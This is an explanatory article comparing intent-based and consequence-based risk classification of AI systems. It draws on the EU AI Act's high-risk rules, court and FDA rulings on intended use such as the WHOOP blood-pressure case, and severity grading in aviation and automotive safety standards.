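# Classifying AI risk by designer intent or by the consequences of failure

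## Two ways to decide which AI systems need strict oversight

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort systems into classes, and the class determines how much testing, documentation and supervision a system gets. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, works this way. Regulators therefore need a test for deciding which systems call for strict oversight.

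Under *intent-based classification*, regulators decide how strictly to oversee an AI system based on the use its maker designed it for or offers it for. Under *consequence-based classification*, they decide based on how severe the harm could be if the system fails or someone misuses it, whatever its purpose. The two approaches often give the same result. In *Classifying AI Systems*, Aiken (2021) compared AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, with a missile defence system. Both act with a high degree of autonomy, but the Go program affects only the game. Under either approach, the Go program gets light oversight and the missile system gets strict oversight.

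The two methods give different answers when a maker sells a system for a harmless purpose but the system could do serious damage in another use. Some regulators avoid choosing between the methods by setting *capability thresholds*, which place a model under stricter oversight when its measured ability, or a stand-in such as training compute, exceeds a set level. Export control of goods with both civil and military uses is an older approach to the same problem.

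### What a classification does

An AI system's classification determines who must test it, keep records on it, report on it or ask permission to sell it. The classification applies before the system has harmed anyone, when nobody yet knows how it will behave in use.

In 2018, the German Data Ethics Commission proposed a scheme that bases the duties for each class of application on its potential for harm. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) describe its five levels in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*. Applications with no potential for harm, or a negligible one, need no special measures. Those with some potential for harm are subject to duties such as transparency. If the potential is regular or significant, the operator may need advance approval. If it is serious, the operator may also have to provide a live interface through which a supervisory body continuously monitors the system.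 Applications with an untenable potential for harm are completely or partially banned.

The AI Act's strictly regulated tier below prohibition is called *high-risk*. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for this tier start to apply in December 2027 and extend in August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as those with their own EU safety laws.

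Mökander and colleagues call a classification scheme overinclusive when it catches systems that need no extra oversight, and underinclusive when it misses systems that pose the risks the rules address. They found that existing schemes follow one of three models. The *switch* is a yes-or-no condition, such as whether a system acts autonomously and adapts to its context. It is easy to remember and apply, but it divides a continuum in two, so it tends to include too many systems or too few. The *ladder* ranks uses by potential for harm and imposes heavier duties on the riskier ones, as the German scheme does. It copes well with new technology because it does not depend on technical details, but someone must assess the risk of every use in advance, and a manager who wants a project to go ahead has reason to rate its risk as low. The *matrix* scores a system on several dimensions, such as its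 context, data, model and task. It captures the most information but takes the most resources to run, and its categories quickly become outdated. Mökander and colleagues conclude that designers must trade off fit, simplicity and stability over time.

These three models specify the structure of a classification but not its criteria. A switch can depend on the maker's stated purpose or on the worst harm a regulator can foresee, and a matrix can include both. The AI Act also combines models. It uses a switch to decide whether something is an AI system, then a ladder to decide how heavily to regulate it.

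A regulator classifying an AI system has only forecasts to rely on, while a court hearing a claim for damages can examine what happened, who did it and what they knew. A system's classification also doesn't determine who is at fault. A hospital may be at fault for an injury involving a lightly regulated program, and the maker of a strictly regulated program may have done everything right even though a patient died. The AI Act uses a separate term, "serious incident", for harm that has already occurred. The term covers deaths, serious damage to health or property, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

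Nor is it the same as sorting risks by their cause. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) group the risks of general-purpose AI under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, where systemic risks come from wide deployment across society, such as lost jobs or weakened critical thinking. That grouping helps a reader find the right remedy. It does not tell a regulator which products to supervise, because a single chatbot can appear under all three headings: a fraudster writes scam messages with it, it gives an honest user false medical advice, and millions of people come to lean on it. (EU law uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.)

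### Three things called intent

A *model* is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A *system* is the product people use, built from one or more models and other parts such as a chat window or a content filter. A *general-purpose model* can do many distinct tasks and go into many different systems. The law also distinguishes a system's *provider* from its *deployer*. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while the deployer uses it in its own work.

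"Intent" can mean at least three things. It can mean what the engineers and executives wanted the system to do, whether or not they disclosed it. It can mean the purpose the company states in documents for customers and authorities. It can also mean the objective built into the design, such as the quantity that training pushes the model to maximise or the goal that an operator writes into its instructions.

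The three can differ within one product. A company might privately hope that police forces will buy its photo-search tool, describe it in the brochure as a way to organise family albums, and train it to match faces as accurately as possible. Even when the maker conceals nothing, the built-in objective can differ from what the maker wanted. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification, in which the objective developers specify is an imperfect proxy for their goal and the system behaves in ways they did not want.

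The law mostly relies on documents to establish intent. Article 3 of the AI Act defines *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions for use, sales material, statements and technical documentation. An inspector can therefore read the evidence of intent, and private aims don't count unless they are written down. The Act also refers to a system's built-in objective in its definition of an AI system, which covers machines that pursue "explicit or implicit objectives". That objective helps determine whether the Act applies at all. The stated purpose matters at the next step, where the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist for companies, has the reader establish the purpose "as specified by the provider" before looking at any list of high-risk uses.

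From here on, intent means the stated purpose unless the text specifies another sense.

### Failure, severity, risk and capability

Consequence-based classification is also ambiguous, because "fails" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, a system fails when it malfunctions, for example by inventing a fact, crashing or giving the wrong answer. In the broad sense, failure also includes misuse, where the system works correctly but someone uses it in a harmful way, such as a criminal using a program to write fluent scam letters.

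Misuse need not be malicious. The AI Act uses the term *reasonably foreseeable misuse* for use outside a system's intended purpose that is predictable from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A tired nurse asking a writing tool a medical question would be an example.

Even if failure means only malfunction, it depends partly on intent. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. When a writing tool gives a nurse a bad medical answer, it has failed to operate as the nurse intended, but perhaps not as the developer intended, since the developer never meant it for medicine. A regulator who counts only malfunctions therefore still has to decide whether to judge a system by its developer's intent or its user's.

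Then there is the question of how to measure the harm. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it happened, and *probability* is how likely it is to happen. *Risk*, in Article 3 and in the safety report alike, is the combination of the two. Neither text gives a formula, but the simplest combination is multiplication:

$$\text{risk} = \text{probability} \times \text{severity}$$

Suppose one system has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing €1,000 of damage, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing €100 million. The expected loss is €100 a year in both cases, so classifying by risk would put them in the same class. Consequence-based classification as defined above is based on severity, so it would treat the second system far more strictly because its failure would be 100,000 times worse. Many schemes that people call "risk-based" would at least try to account for probability. However,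 Mökander and colleagues note that exact probabilities are seldom known for real uses, which pushes assessors back towards severity even in these schemes.

Severity depends more on a system's use than on its setting. A hospital is a critical place, but Mökander and colleagues point out that the program that tracks its administrative staff's working hours need not be a critical system. In Aiken's survey, more than 360 respondents read short descriptions of real AI systems and made over 1,800 classifications. They assigned the right level of impact fairly consistently but struggled with the level of autonomy, and their answers varied more when a description did not mention a specific use. Because respondents were applying levels that researchers had defined, the survey does not show that those levels predict harm. Still, the results suggest that classifying systems by impact is workable when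 the use is known and harder when it is not.

*Capability* is what a model or system can do. Harm also requires other conditions, such as a person with a motive, access to a target and weak defences. Finding flaws in software is one example of a capability. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted. This is a strong capability, but it is less clear how much damage it could do. Bengio and colleagues report that success at analysing source code does not reliably carry over to settings where the attacker cannot see the code. Defenders can also use the same skill to repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

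According to a European Parliament briefing, the AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

### One assistant, three situations

A hypothetical product shows how the two tests differ. A company builds an assistant on a general-purpose model and sells it for drafting documents such as letters, minutes and summaries. A hospital buys it, and after a few months emergency department staff begin to paste in patients' notes and ask which patient a doctor should see first. Another customer discovers that the assistant can find flaws in program code that an intruder could exploit. The company has not changed the model since selling it.

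The table gives the class each test would produce. "Light" means few or no special duties, and "strict" means duties such as testing, documentation or prior approval.

| Situation | Intended purpose | Consequences, counting malfunctions only | Consequences, counting misuse too | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company sells the assistant for drafting | Light, if all its documents limit the assistant to drafting | Light: an error spoils a document | Strict, if regulators foresee the later uses | Depends on the model's test results |
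| The hospital ranks emergency patients with it | Light for the product as sold, strict for the hospital's version | Strict, judged by the hospital's purpose: a wrong ranking can delay urgent care | Strict | Same as before, since the model is the same |
| A customer finds software flaws with it | Light, unless the company offers it for a strictly regulated use | Light: the assistant is working properly | Strict: intruders could exploit the flaws | Same again, unless the discovery prompts a new test |

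The entries for intended purpose follow current EU law and some draft guidance. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, covers systems intended to triage emergency patients, so the hospital's version needs strict oversight. The hospital may then have the obligations of a provider. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an organisation can take on those obligations if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

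The "if" in the first row also matters because the European Commission would deem a product's intended purpose to include high-risk uses when the company presents it as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently rule those uses out. Advertising the assistant as "help with any task in any workplace" could therefore make it high-risk from the day it went on sale, without any change to its software.

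## The case for classifying by intended purpose

Under EU product-safety law, the same product can face different requirements depending on what its maker sells it for. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that engineers lay in the ground to reinforce or drain it. A manufacturer must meet one European standard to sell a geotextile for roads and a different one to sell it for dams. The AI Act takes its structure from EU product-safety law.

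The main argument for classifying by intended purpose is that nobody can judge a test result without knowing what the product is for. An engineer can measure how fast water passes through a fabric, but has to know where the fabric will be used to decide whether that is fast enough. Similarly, Boine and Rolnick point out that a system for hiring or immigration may need to be more accurate than an app that recognises songs. They also describe a French case in which a court cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres taller than advertised. Most buyers would have had no claim, but the seller had sold this pony for competitions with a height limit. Article 3 of the AI Act likewise defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a provider has to state that purpose before it can measure performance.

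A purpose test also lets a company work out its duties before it sells anything. The company chooses what to offer the product for, so it can look up the rules before it spends money on design, and it doesn't have to predict everything that strangers might do with it. If a customer later picks a different use, responsibility can move to the customer, who usually knows the new setting better than the maker does. (Article 25 of the Act works this way for some changes of purpose.)

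Supporters also want harmless uses to stay free of special duties. In their view, a company with a song-recognition app should not have to test and document it as a surveillance product merely because someone could adapt the matching technique to identify speakers. Ebers (2024) adds in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that rules about applications are technology-neutral. They treat technologies with equivalent effects alike, and legislators don't have to rewrite them each time the technology changes. Ebers nonetheless sharply criticizes how the AI Act applies this approach.

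### How the AI Act decides that a system is high-risk

The European Commission said in a 2020 White Paper, which Boine and Rolnick quote, that it would generally treat an AI application as high-risk when both the sector and the intended use involved significant risks. EU legislators later adopted a longer test. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text with the July 2026 changes included.

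A provider starts with the definition of intended purpose in Article 3(12), which covers both the use itself and "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider gives in its documents. A provider can therefore limit a diagnostic tool to adults, or to use under a specialist's supervision, and those limits become part of the purpose. Article 6 then sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

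**The product route.** Annex I lists EU product laws. The examples that Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, gives include the laws on toys, radio equipment and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk on this route if it meets two conditions:

- The system is itself a product under one of those laws, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product.
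- The law in question requires a third-party conformity assessment, meaning an assessment by someone other than the maker, before the product goes on sale.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, redefined "safety component" because the term's meaning had caused problems. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance, where safety is not involved.

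The exclusion alone would have made the test depend almost entirely on purpose. But under Article 6(1b), a system still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Suppose a program adjusts the burner in a gas boiler. Its maker intends it to save fuel, which points to exclusion, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could fill a house with carbon monoxide. In the product route, the Act therefore already combines the maker's purpose with the consequences of a malfunction.

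The 2026 regulation also moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

**The list route.** Annex III covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential public and private services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
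- justice and democratic processes

Annex III lists particular uses within each area, so a system is not high-risk merely because it works in one of these areas. The list can also treat two uses of the same technique differently. The text in Statewatch's *Annex I*, a reprint of the list, includes remote biometric identification, such as identifying a person by comparing faces with a database. It leaves out systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The technology may be much the same, but only the first use can identify people who have not presented themselves for a check.

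A listed system can still escape the class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The exemption applies when the provider intends the system to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
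- do preparatory work for an assessment that Annex III covers

Take two recruitment tools. One finds duplicate applications and deletes the extra copies, and the other scores applicants on how well they are likely to perform. Both assist with hiring. The first could qualify as a narrow procedural task. The second cannot use the exemption at all, because it profiles people, and Article 6(3) keeps any listed system that does so in the high-risk class. (Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for example their performance at work.)

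The provider first decides whether the exemption applies. Under Article 6(4), it must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to authorities on request. The European Union shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept the duty to register.

### Where foreseeable misuse comes in

Legislators did not assume that people follow instructions. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the concept has most of its practical effect through Article 9, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process throughout the system's life.

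In that process, the provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. It then estimates the risks that could arise in intended use and under foreseeable misuse, adds what it learns from monitoring after sale, and adopts measures until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. For example, the instructions for the tool that scores applicants might tell recruiters to read every application, but a busy recruiter might reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. The provider should expect this and could, for example, remove the single overall score or show the reasons next to it.

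Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving adequate technical information. More importantly for classification, it applies only to systems that Article 6 already classifies as high-risk. Foreseeable misuse affects how much the provider of a high-risk system must do, but it does not normally make another system high-risk. A provider whose product has a harmless purpose and a dangerous, entirely predictable misuse may therefore have no duties under Article 9.

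One of the Act's newest prohibitions treats misuse differently. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system for that purpose, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and its design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for that purpose. So for this harm, EU legislators kept the purpose test for deployers but decided not to rely only on a provider's stated purpose.

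The 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those on the Annex I route. A system on the market before its start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

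### How severity shaped the list

Annex III lists software for marking exams because a wrong mark can lose someone a university place. A use's presence on the list does not imply that the company selling the software means any harm.

According to *Recital 52 Classification and regulation of high-risk AI systems* (ai-act-law.eu), part of the Act's preamble, stand-alone systems belong in the high-risk class if they pose a high risk of harm "in light of their intended purpose", considering both the severity and the probability of the harm. Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III if providers intend the systems for one of the annex's eight existing areas and the risk is at least as great as that from systems already on the list.

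Article 7(2) gives eleven criteria for judging that risk, the first of which is intended purpose. Most of the others concern consequences, such as whether the use has already caused harm, how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether anyone could reverse it. The Commission must also consider whether people can avoid depending on the system's output, and whether they are vulnerable in relation to the organisation using it. The Commission can remove a use from the list if, under the same criteria, the use no longer poses significant risks.

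Under the EU AI Act, legislators, and later the Commission, judge severity in advance for a whole category of uses. The provider's stated purpose then determines whether a given system falls in that category. Providers can therefore classify a system without forecasting harm, but this approach also limits which uses the Commission can add. If a dangerous use appears outside the eight areas the Act lists, the Commission can't add it under Article 7, however severe the harm, and legislators would have to amend the Act.

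It is less clear how carefully anyone applied these criteria to the original list. According to recital 52, legislators used the same method and criteria that apply to later amendments. Ebers found no official document explaining how they did so, and concludes that the categories came out of a political compromise and are "largely arbitrary". In its impact assessment, which Ebers quotes, the Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce because data and monitoring were lacking. The lack of evidence is therefore understandable, but it means the severity judgments behind Annex III are partly guesses.

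### How European courts read a maker's purpose

A purpose test would be worthless if a company could escape it by labelling its product "not for medical use". Medical device law has dealt with this problem for longer than AI law has, and two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show how much weight a maker's own description of its product carries.

The first is *Brain Products* (case C-219/11), from 2012. BioSemi sold a system for recording electrical signals from the human brain without certifying it as a medical device. A competitor, Brain Products, sued to stop the sales. BioSemi answered that it had not intended the system for medical use. The legal definition of a medical device included products for investigating a "physiological process". That part of the definition did not contain the word "medical", so a German court asked whether every such product qualified.

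The Court of Justice held that a product that investigates a bodily process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The judges gave the example of sports equipment that measures how organs function. If every such product counted as a medical device, makers would have to get their products certified without any justification. The court therefore decided the case on the argument that harmless uses should be left alone.

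In *Snitem* (C-329/16, 2017), the Court looked more closely at what the product did. Philips sold hospital software for intensive care and anaesthesia. One function used a patient's data to detect harmful interactions, excessive doses and drugs the patient should not take. France required its own national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe, and Philips and a trade association, Snitem, challenged the rule. The Court held that software is a medical device in respect of such a function, even though it doesn't act directly on the body. A program that only stores or transmits patient data does not qualify.

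Two features of *Snitem* matter for AI. The Court required a medical purpose but judged it by what the function was for, so a maker who called the dose check an administrative aid would probably have lost. The Court also allowed one product to contain both regulated and unregulated modules and left the manufacturer to identify which were which, so a company can accept strict duties for one function without taking them on for the whole product. Classification as a medical device even helped Philips, because a product that met the EU requirements did not need a second approval from France.

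### Objective intent in the United States

American law uses the term "intended use" and lets regulators consider more kinds of evidence for it than the AI Act mentions. Under the rule for medical devices, 21 CFR 801.4, intended use means the *objective intent* of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer this from what those people say, from the product's design or composition, and from the circumstances in which they distribute it, without needing a private admission of intent. Article 3(12) of the AI Act mentions only information that the provider supplies, although the provider's technical documentation will usually describe the design.

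The FDA amended this rule in 2021 to settle a dispute over whether a manufacturer that knows about a use also intends it. Doctors may lawfully use an approved device for something its label doesn't mention, which is known as off-label use, and manufacturers often find out. An older version of the rule could be read to mean that a manufacturer who knew about an off-label use had to provide labelling for it, as though the manufacturer had intended that use. Under the amended rule, the FDA does not treat a firm as intending a new use solely because it knows that health care providers prescribe or use an authorised device that way.

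The word "solely" limits the protection. The maker's knowledge of off-label use can still count alongside other evidence, such as a sales team that visits only the specialists who use the device that way. But what customers do cannot by itself change the maker's purpose. Supporters of purpose-based rules have good reason to want this protection, because without it a firm would take on new duties by studying how people used its products and could avoid them by not finding out.

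Labels that read "research use only" raise the opposite problem, where a firm states a narrow purpose but may sell for a wider one. US rules let companies supply certain laboratory tests for research without the usual authorisation if the label says that they are not for use in diagnosis. Scientists need materials that nobody has yet proved fit for patients, but the exemption also tempts companies that want to sell to hospitals. In guidance from 2013, the FDA said that the label does not by itself establish a test's purpose and that it would consider all the circumstances of distribution. Evidence against the label can include advertising that makes claims about a test's clinical performance, or specialised help for a clinical laboratory that wants to use the test on patients.

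The AI Act has a similar exemption in Article 2(6), which excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The American experience suggests that European authorities will have to check sales practices as well as labels to keep this exemption narrow.

### The dispute over WHOOP's blood-pressure readings

In 2025 the FDA applied the objective-intent rule to Blood Pressure Insights, a feature of WHOOP's fitness wristbands that relies on a trained model. The feature takes one calibration reading from an ordinary cuff, then estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate, heart-rate variability and blood flow during sleep. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the company trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members. WHOOP had no FDA authorisation for the feature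 and argued that it did not need any, because US law excludes software intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle if the software is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, rejected this argument. The agency reasoned that a blood-pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a product that provides one is for diagnosis whether or not its maker uses the word. It pointed to the design, which showed the reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge to indicate a target range, and to WHOOP's claim to deliver "medical-grade" insights. The agency found that the company's disclaimers did not outweigh this evidence. It also cited evidence that people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension. Under the 2021 rule, such use could not prove intent on its own, but the agency used it to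 show that the disclaimers were not working.

In the letter, the FDA also wrote that estimating blood pressure "is not a low-risk function", even if WHOOP intended the feature only for wellness. A falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension, who might then blame nerves for a high reading at the doctor's office. Hypertension often has no symptoms to warn the patient, and delayed treatment can lead to a stroke, heart attack or kidney failure. The FDA's wellness policy covers only low-risk products, so a wellness purpose alone would not have exempted this feature.

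*Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025), written by lawyers who follow the agency, criticized the letter as "an aggressive approach" to a wellness product. The letter fits poorly with *Brain Products*, where the judges gave equipment that measures bodily functions for sport as an example of something that is not a medical device. The European court started from the maker's purpose, while the FDA started from what people normally do with the measurement.

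WHOOP kept selling the feature while it negotiated. In January 2026 the FDA issued new wellness guidance. SGB Media reports that, under this guidance, blood-pressure measurements need not be regulated as medical devices when people use them solely for wellness. By late June the agency had closed the matter, writing to WHOOP that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the modified version, given the company's changes to the product and its labelling and consistent with the new guidance.

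Supporters of purpose-based classification can point to this outcome, because the regulator looked past the disclaimers, the company changed both the product and its label, and customers kept a feature that many of them wanted. But the FDA only declined to enforce the requirements for this version of the product, and it did not withdraw its earlier reasoning. The danger it described in 2025, that someone with hypertension could get a falsely low reading, remains unless the changes made such errors less likely or led users to rely less on the numbers. The letter did not explain which changes had mattered. The case shows that officials can determine a company's purpose from objective evidence, but also that they can choose a different level of oversight a year later on similar evidence.

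### Ebers's objection to fixed lists

Ebers agrees that regulators should look at applications, and objects to deciding the matter with a fixed list. Under Annex III, nobody has to show that a particular system poses a high risk before its provider takes on high-risk duties. The list settles that in advance for typical cases. As a result, Ebers argues, the Act regulates some systems too heavily and others too lightly. (CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research, though Ebers states that the views are the author's own.)

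On the first problem, Ebers mentions tools that detect duplicates in datasets or improve the language of a text. In a listed area, such a tool can fall under Annex III even though it poses no serious risk. Its provider can claim the Article 6(3) exemption, but must justify the claim and keep the documentation. A system that identifies public figures in a broadcaster's archive by face or voice, which the European Commission classes as high-risk, may be another example. Failing to recognise a politician in old footage is much less serious than a false match in a police search, but both uses count as remote biometric identification.

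Ebers illustrates the second problem with military AI and autonomous cars, drones and ships. These examples are weaker than they look, because the Act excludes exclusively military systems on the ground that defence largely falls outside EU powers, and vehicles, aircraft and ships have their own safety laws, which are due to incorporate the Act's requirements for AI. Ebers's health care examples are better. A robot that keeps an elderly person company, or an app that gives workout and nutrition advice, may not qualify as a medical device and so may avoid the high-risk class, even though it can affect a vulnerable person's body or mental health. Because Article 9 requires risk management only for high-risk systems, the provider may never have to carry out the assessment that would reveal the risk.

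Ebers also complains that the Act does not weigh benefits against risks. That is true of the test providers apply under Article 6, but Article 7(2) requires the Commission to consider the size and likelihood of a system's benefits when it changes the list.

The usual reply is that lists give certainty. A start-up can compare its sales brochure with Annex III in an afternoon, while a full assessment of its product's possible harms could take months and end in a dispute. EU legislators changed the definition of a safety component in 2026 partly because providers could not tell from the old wording whether their systems were covered. Individual assessment also needs someone to carry it out. A provider that assesses its own system has an incentive to rate the risks as low, as Mökander and colleagues described. An authority would need staff and expertise, and the EU has just postponed its high-risk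 rules partly because member states were late in setting up their authorities.

This reply is convincing for products with one clear use, but less so for the exemption, where a provider has to decide what "materially influencing" a decision means. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but it released only a consultation draft in May.

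The reply also deals with one of Ebers's problems better than the other. A provider whose harmless system is on the list can apply the exemption, though this takes some paperwork. There is no comparable remedy for a dangerous system that is left off the list. Authorities have separate powers to act against a product that turns out to be dangerous, but outside the product route they can't move an individual system into the high-risk class on the basis of the harm it could do. The Commission has to add the whole use to Annex III, and can do so only if that use falls within one of the eight areas.

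## The case for classifying by the consequences of failure

A dangerous system can stay outside the EU's high-risk class because its use isn't on a list. Supporters of consequence-based classification would avoid this by matching the level of oversight to the worst credible outcome.

The first argument for classifying by consequences is that whether a system injures someone doesn't depend on what its designer intended. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the highway. Tesla emphasised that drivers had to stay engaged, with their hands on the wheel. US accident investigators acknowledged human error but also found that the design let the driver disengage for long periods and use the feature in ways that went against the company's guidance. Looking at consequences would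 have led a regulator to ask what happens when the driver stops watching, rather than rely on instructions that assume an attentive driver.

The second argument is about cost. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on their work on critical systems such as aircraft flight control. They point out that the tolerable failure rate for critical systems is orders of magnitude lower than for everyday ones, and that developers can't reach it by applying everyday methods more carefully. Critical systems need different methods, which are slow and expensive. Someone therefore has to decide which systems justify the expense, preferably before development starts, and the size of the possible harm is an obvious basis for deciding.

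### How aviation regulators grade failures

Under US aviation rules, a company seeking approval for an aircraft design must show that failures with worse effects will be rarer. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out five classes of failure. Engineers take each function of the aircraft, such as braking, and ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly. They then classify the failure by its effects on the aircraft, its crew and other people.

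The class also determines how rigorously the company must develop the system. For software, the industry standard DO-178C has five levels of rigour, from A (strictest) to E. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists the number of objectives a developer must meet at each level.

| Class of failure | Typical effects | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
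| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10,000,000 | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

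The probabilities are orders of magnitude, averaged over the flying hours of all aircraft of the type. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives flight controls and autopilots as examples of level A software, braking systems as level B, and flight management systems as level C.

Software needs its own levels because engineers can't test every state of a complex program. The FAA therefore accepts evidence about how the developer wrote and checked the program. At the stricter levels, for example, a developer has to trace the code back to written requirements and test it against them.

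In this scheme, engineers decide how severe a failure would be before they consider how likely it is. A company can't move a catastrophic failure into a lighter class by arguing that it is unlikely, because the catastrophic class already requires the company to show that. This avoids a weakness of multiplying probability by severity, where an optimistic guess about probability can make a disaster look like a small risk. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

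Whether the rules require a piece of equipment doesn't affect its class either. The worst failure of a transponder, which is required, may be minor, while the failure of an optional automatic flight system could be catastrophic. Passenger entertainment systems, which are there for convenience, need much less testing, but the manufacturer still has to show that they can't harm the aircraft or its occupants, for instance by starting a fire. The AI Act would treat the fuel-saving boiler program similarly.

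### Where one in a billion comes from

The target for catastrophic failures dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in ten million for all system failures together. Checking a combined total was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them:

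$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

The 10% was a rough estimate and the 100 was an assumption. The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion figure because safety in service has been acceptable, but it does not accept a calculated probability alone as proof. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculation that puts it below one in a billion is not enough.

Nobody could confirm such a rate by test flying, since one aircraft would need about 114,000 years of continuous flight to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate it by combining the probabilities of separate failures. If a part fails once in a million hours, and its backup already has an undetected failure one time in a thousand, the chance of losing both is one in a billion per hour, provided that the two failures are independent.

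That condition is hard to meet with AI. Two copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers can't assume components will fail independently even when different teams developed them. They also write that current ways of testing AI, such as random tests and *red-teaming* (trying to provoke bad behaviour), "deliver very low confidence". If a regulator put an AI model in the equivalent of level A today, its developer would therefore have no accepted way of showing that it meets the standard.

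Commercial aviation has an excellent safety record. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives a fatality risk for jet aircraft of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Severity classes are only part of the reason, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contribute. But the record shows that an industry can operate under very strict requirements for its most dangerous functions.

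### Cars and the driver's ability to recover

Car engineers have to consider that a driver can often prevent a fault from becoming a crash. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, they score each hazardous event on three scales:

- *severity*, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries)
- *exposure*, from E0 (the driving situation almost never arises) to E4 (it arises often)
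- *controllability*, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control)

A table in the standard converts the scores into a level from A to D. D is the strictest, the reverse of the order used for aircraft. An event that scores zero on any scale needs no special level. Otherwise, the table gives the same result as adding the three scores: a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

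Suppose a power steering fault pulls the wheel hard to one side at motorway speed. The crash could kill someone (S3), cars spend much of their time at such speeds (E4), and most drivers could not hold the car in its lane (C3). The total is 10, so the steering function needs level D. If the fault instead caused only a gentle pull that nearly every driver would correct, controllability would fall to C1. Severity would stay at S3, because a driver who failed to correct the pull could still die, and exposure would stay at E4. The total would then be 8, which gives level B.

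The worst outcome of both faults is a fatal crash, yet the second gets a level two steps lower because the ISO 26262 level depends on more than severity. It also depends on how often people are in danger and whether they can save themselves. It does not depend on how likely the part is to break, and engineers must then reduce that likelihood.

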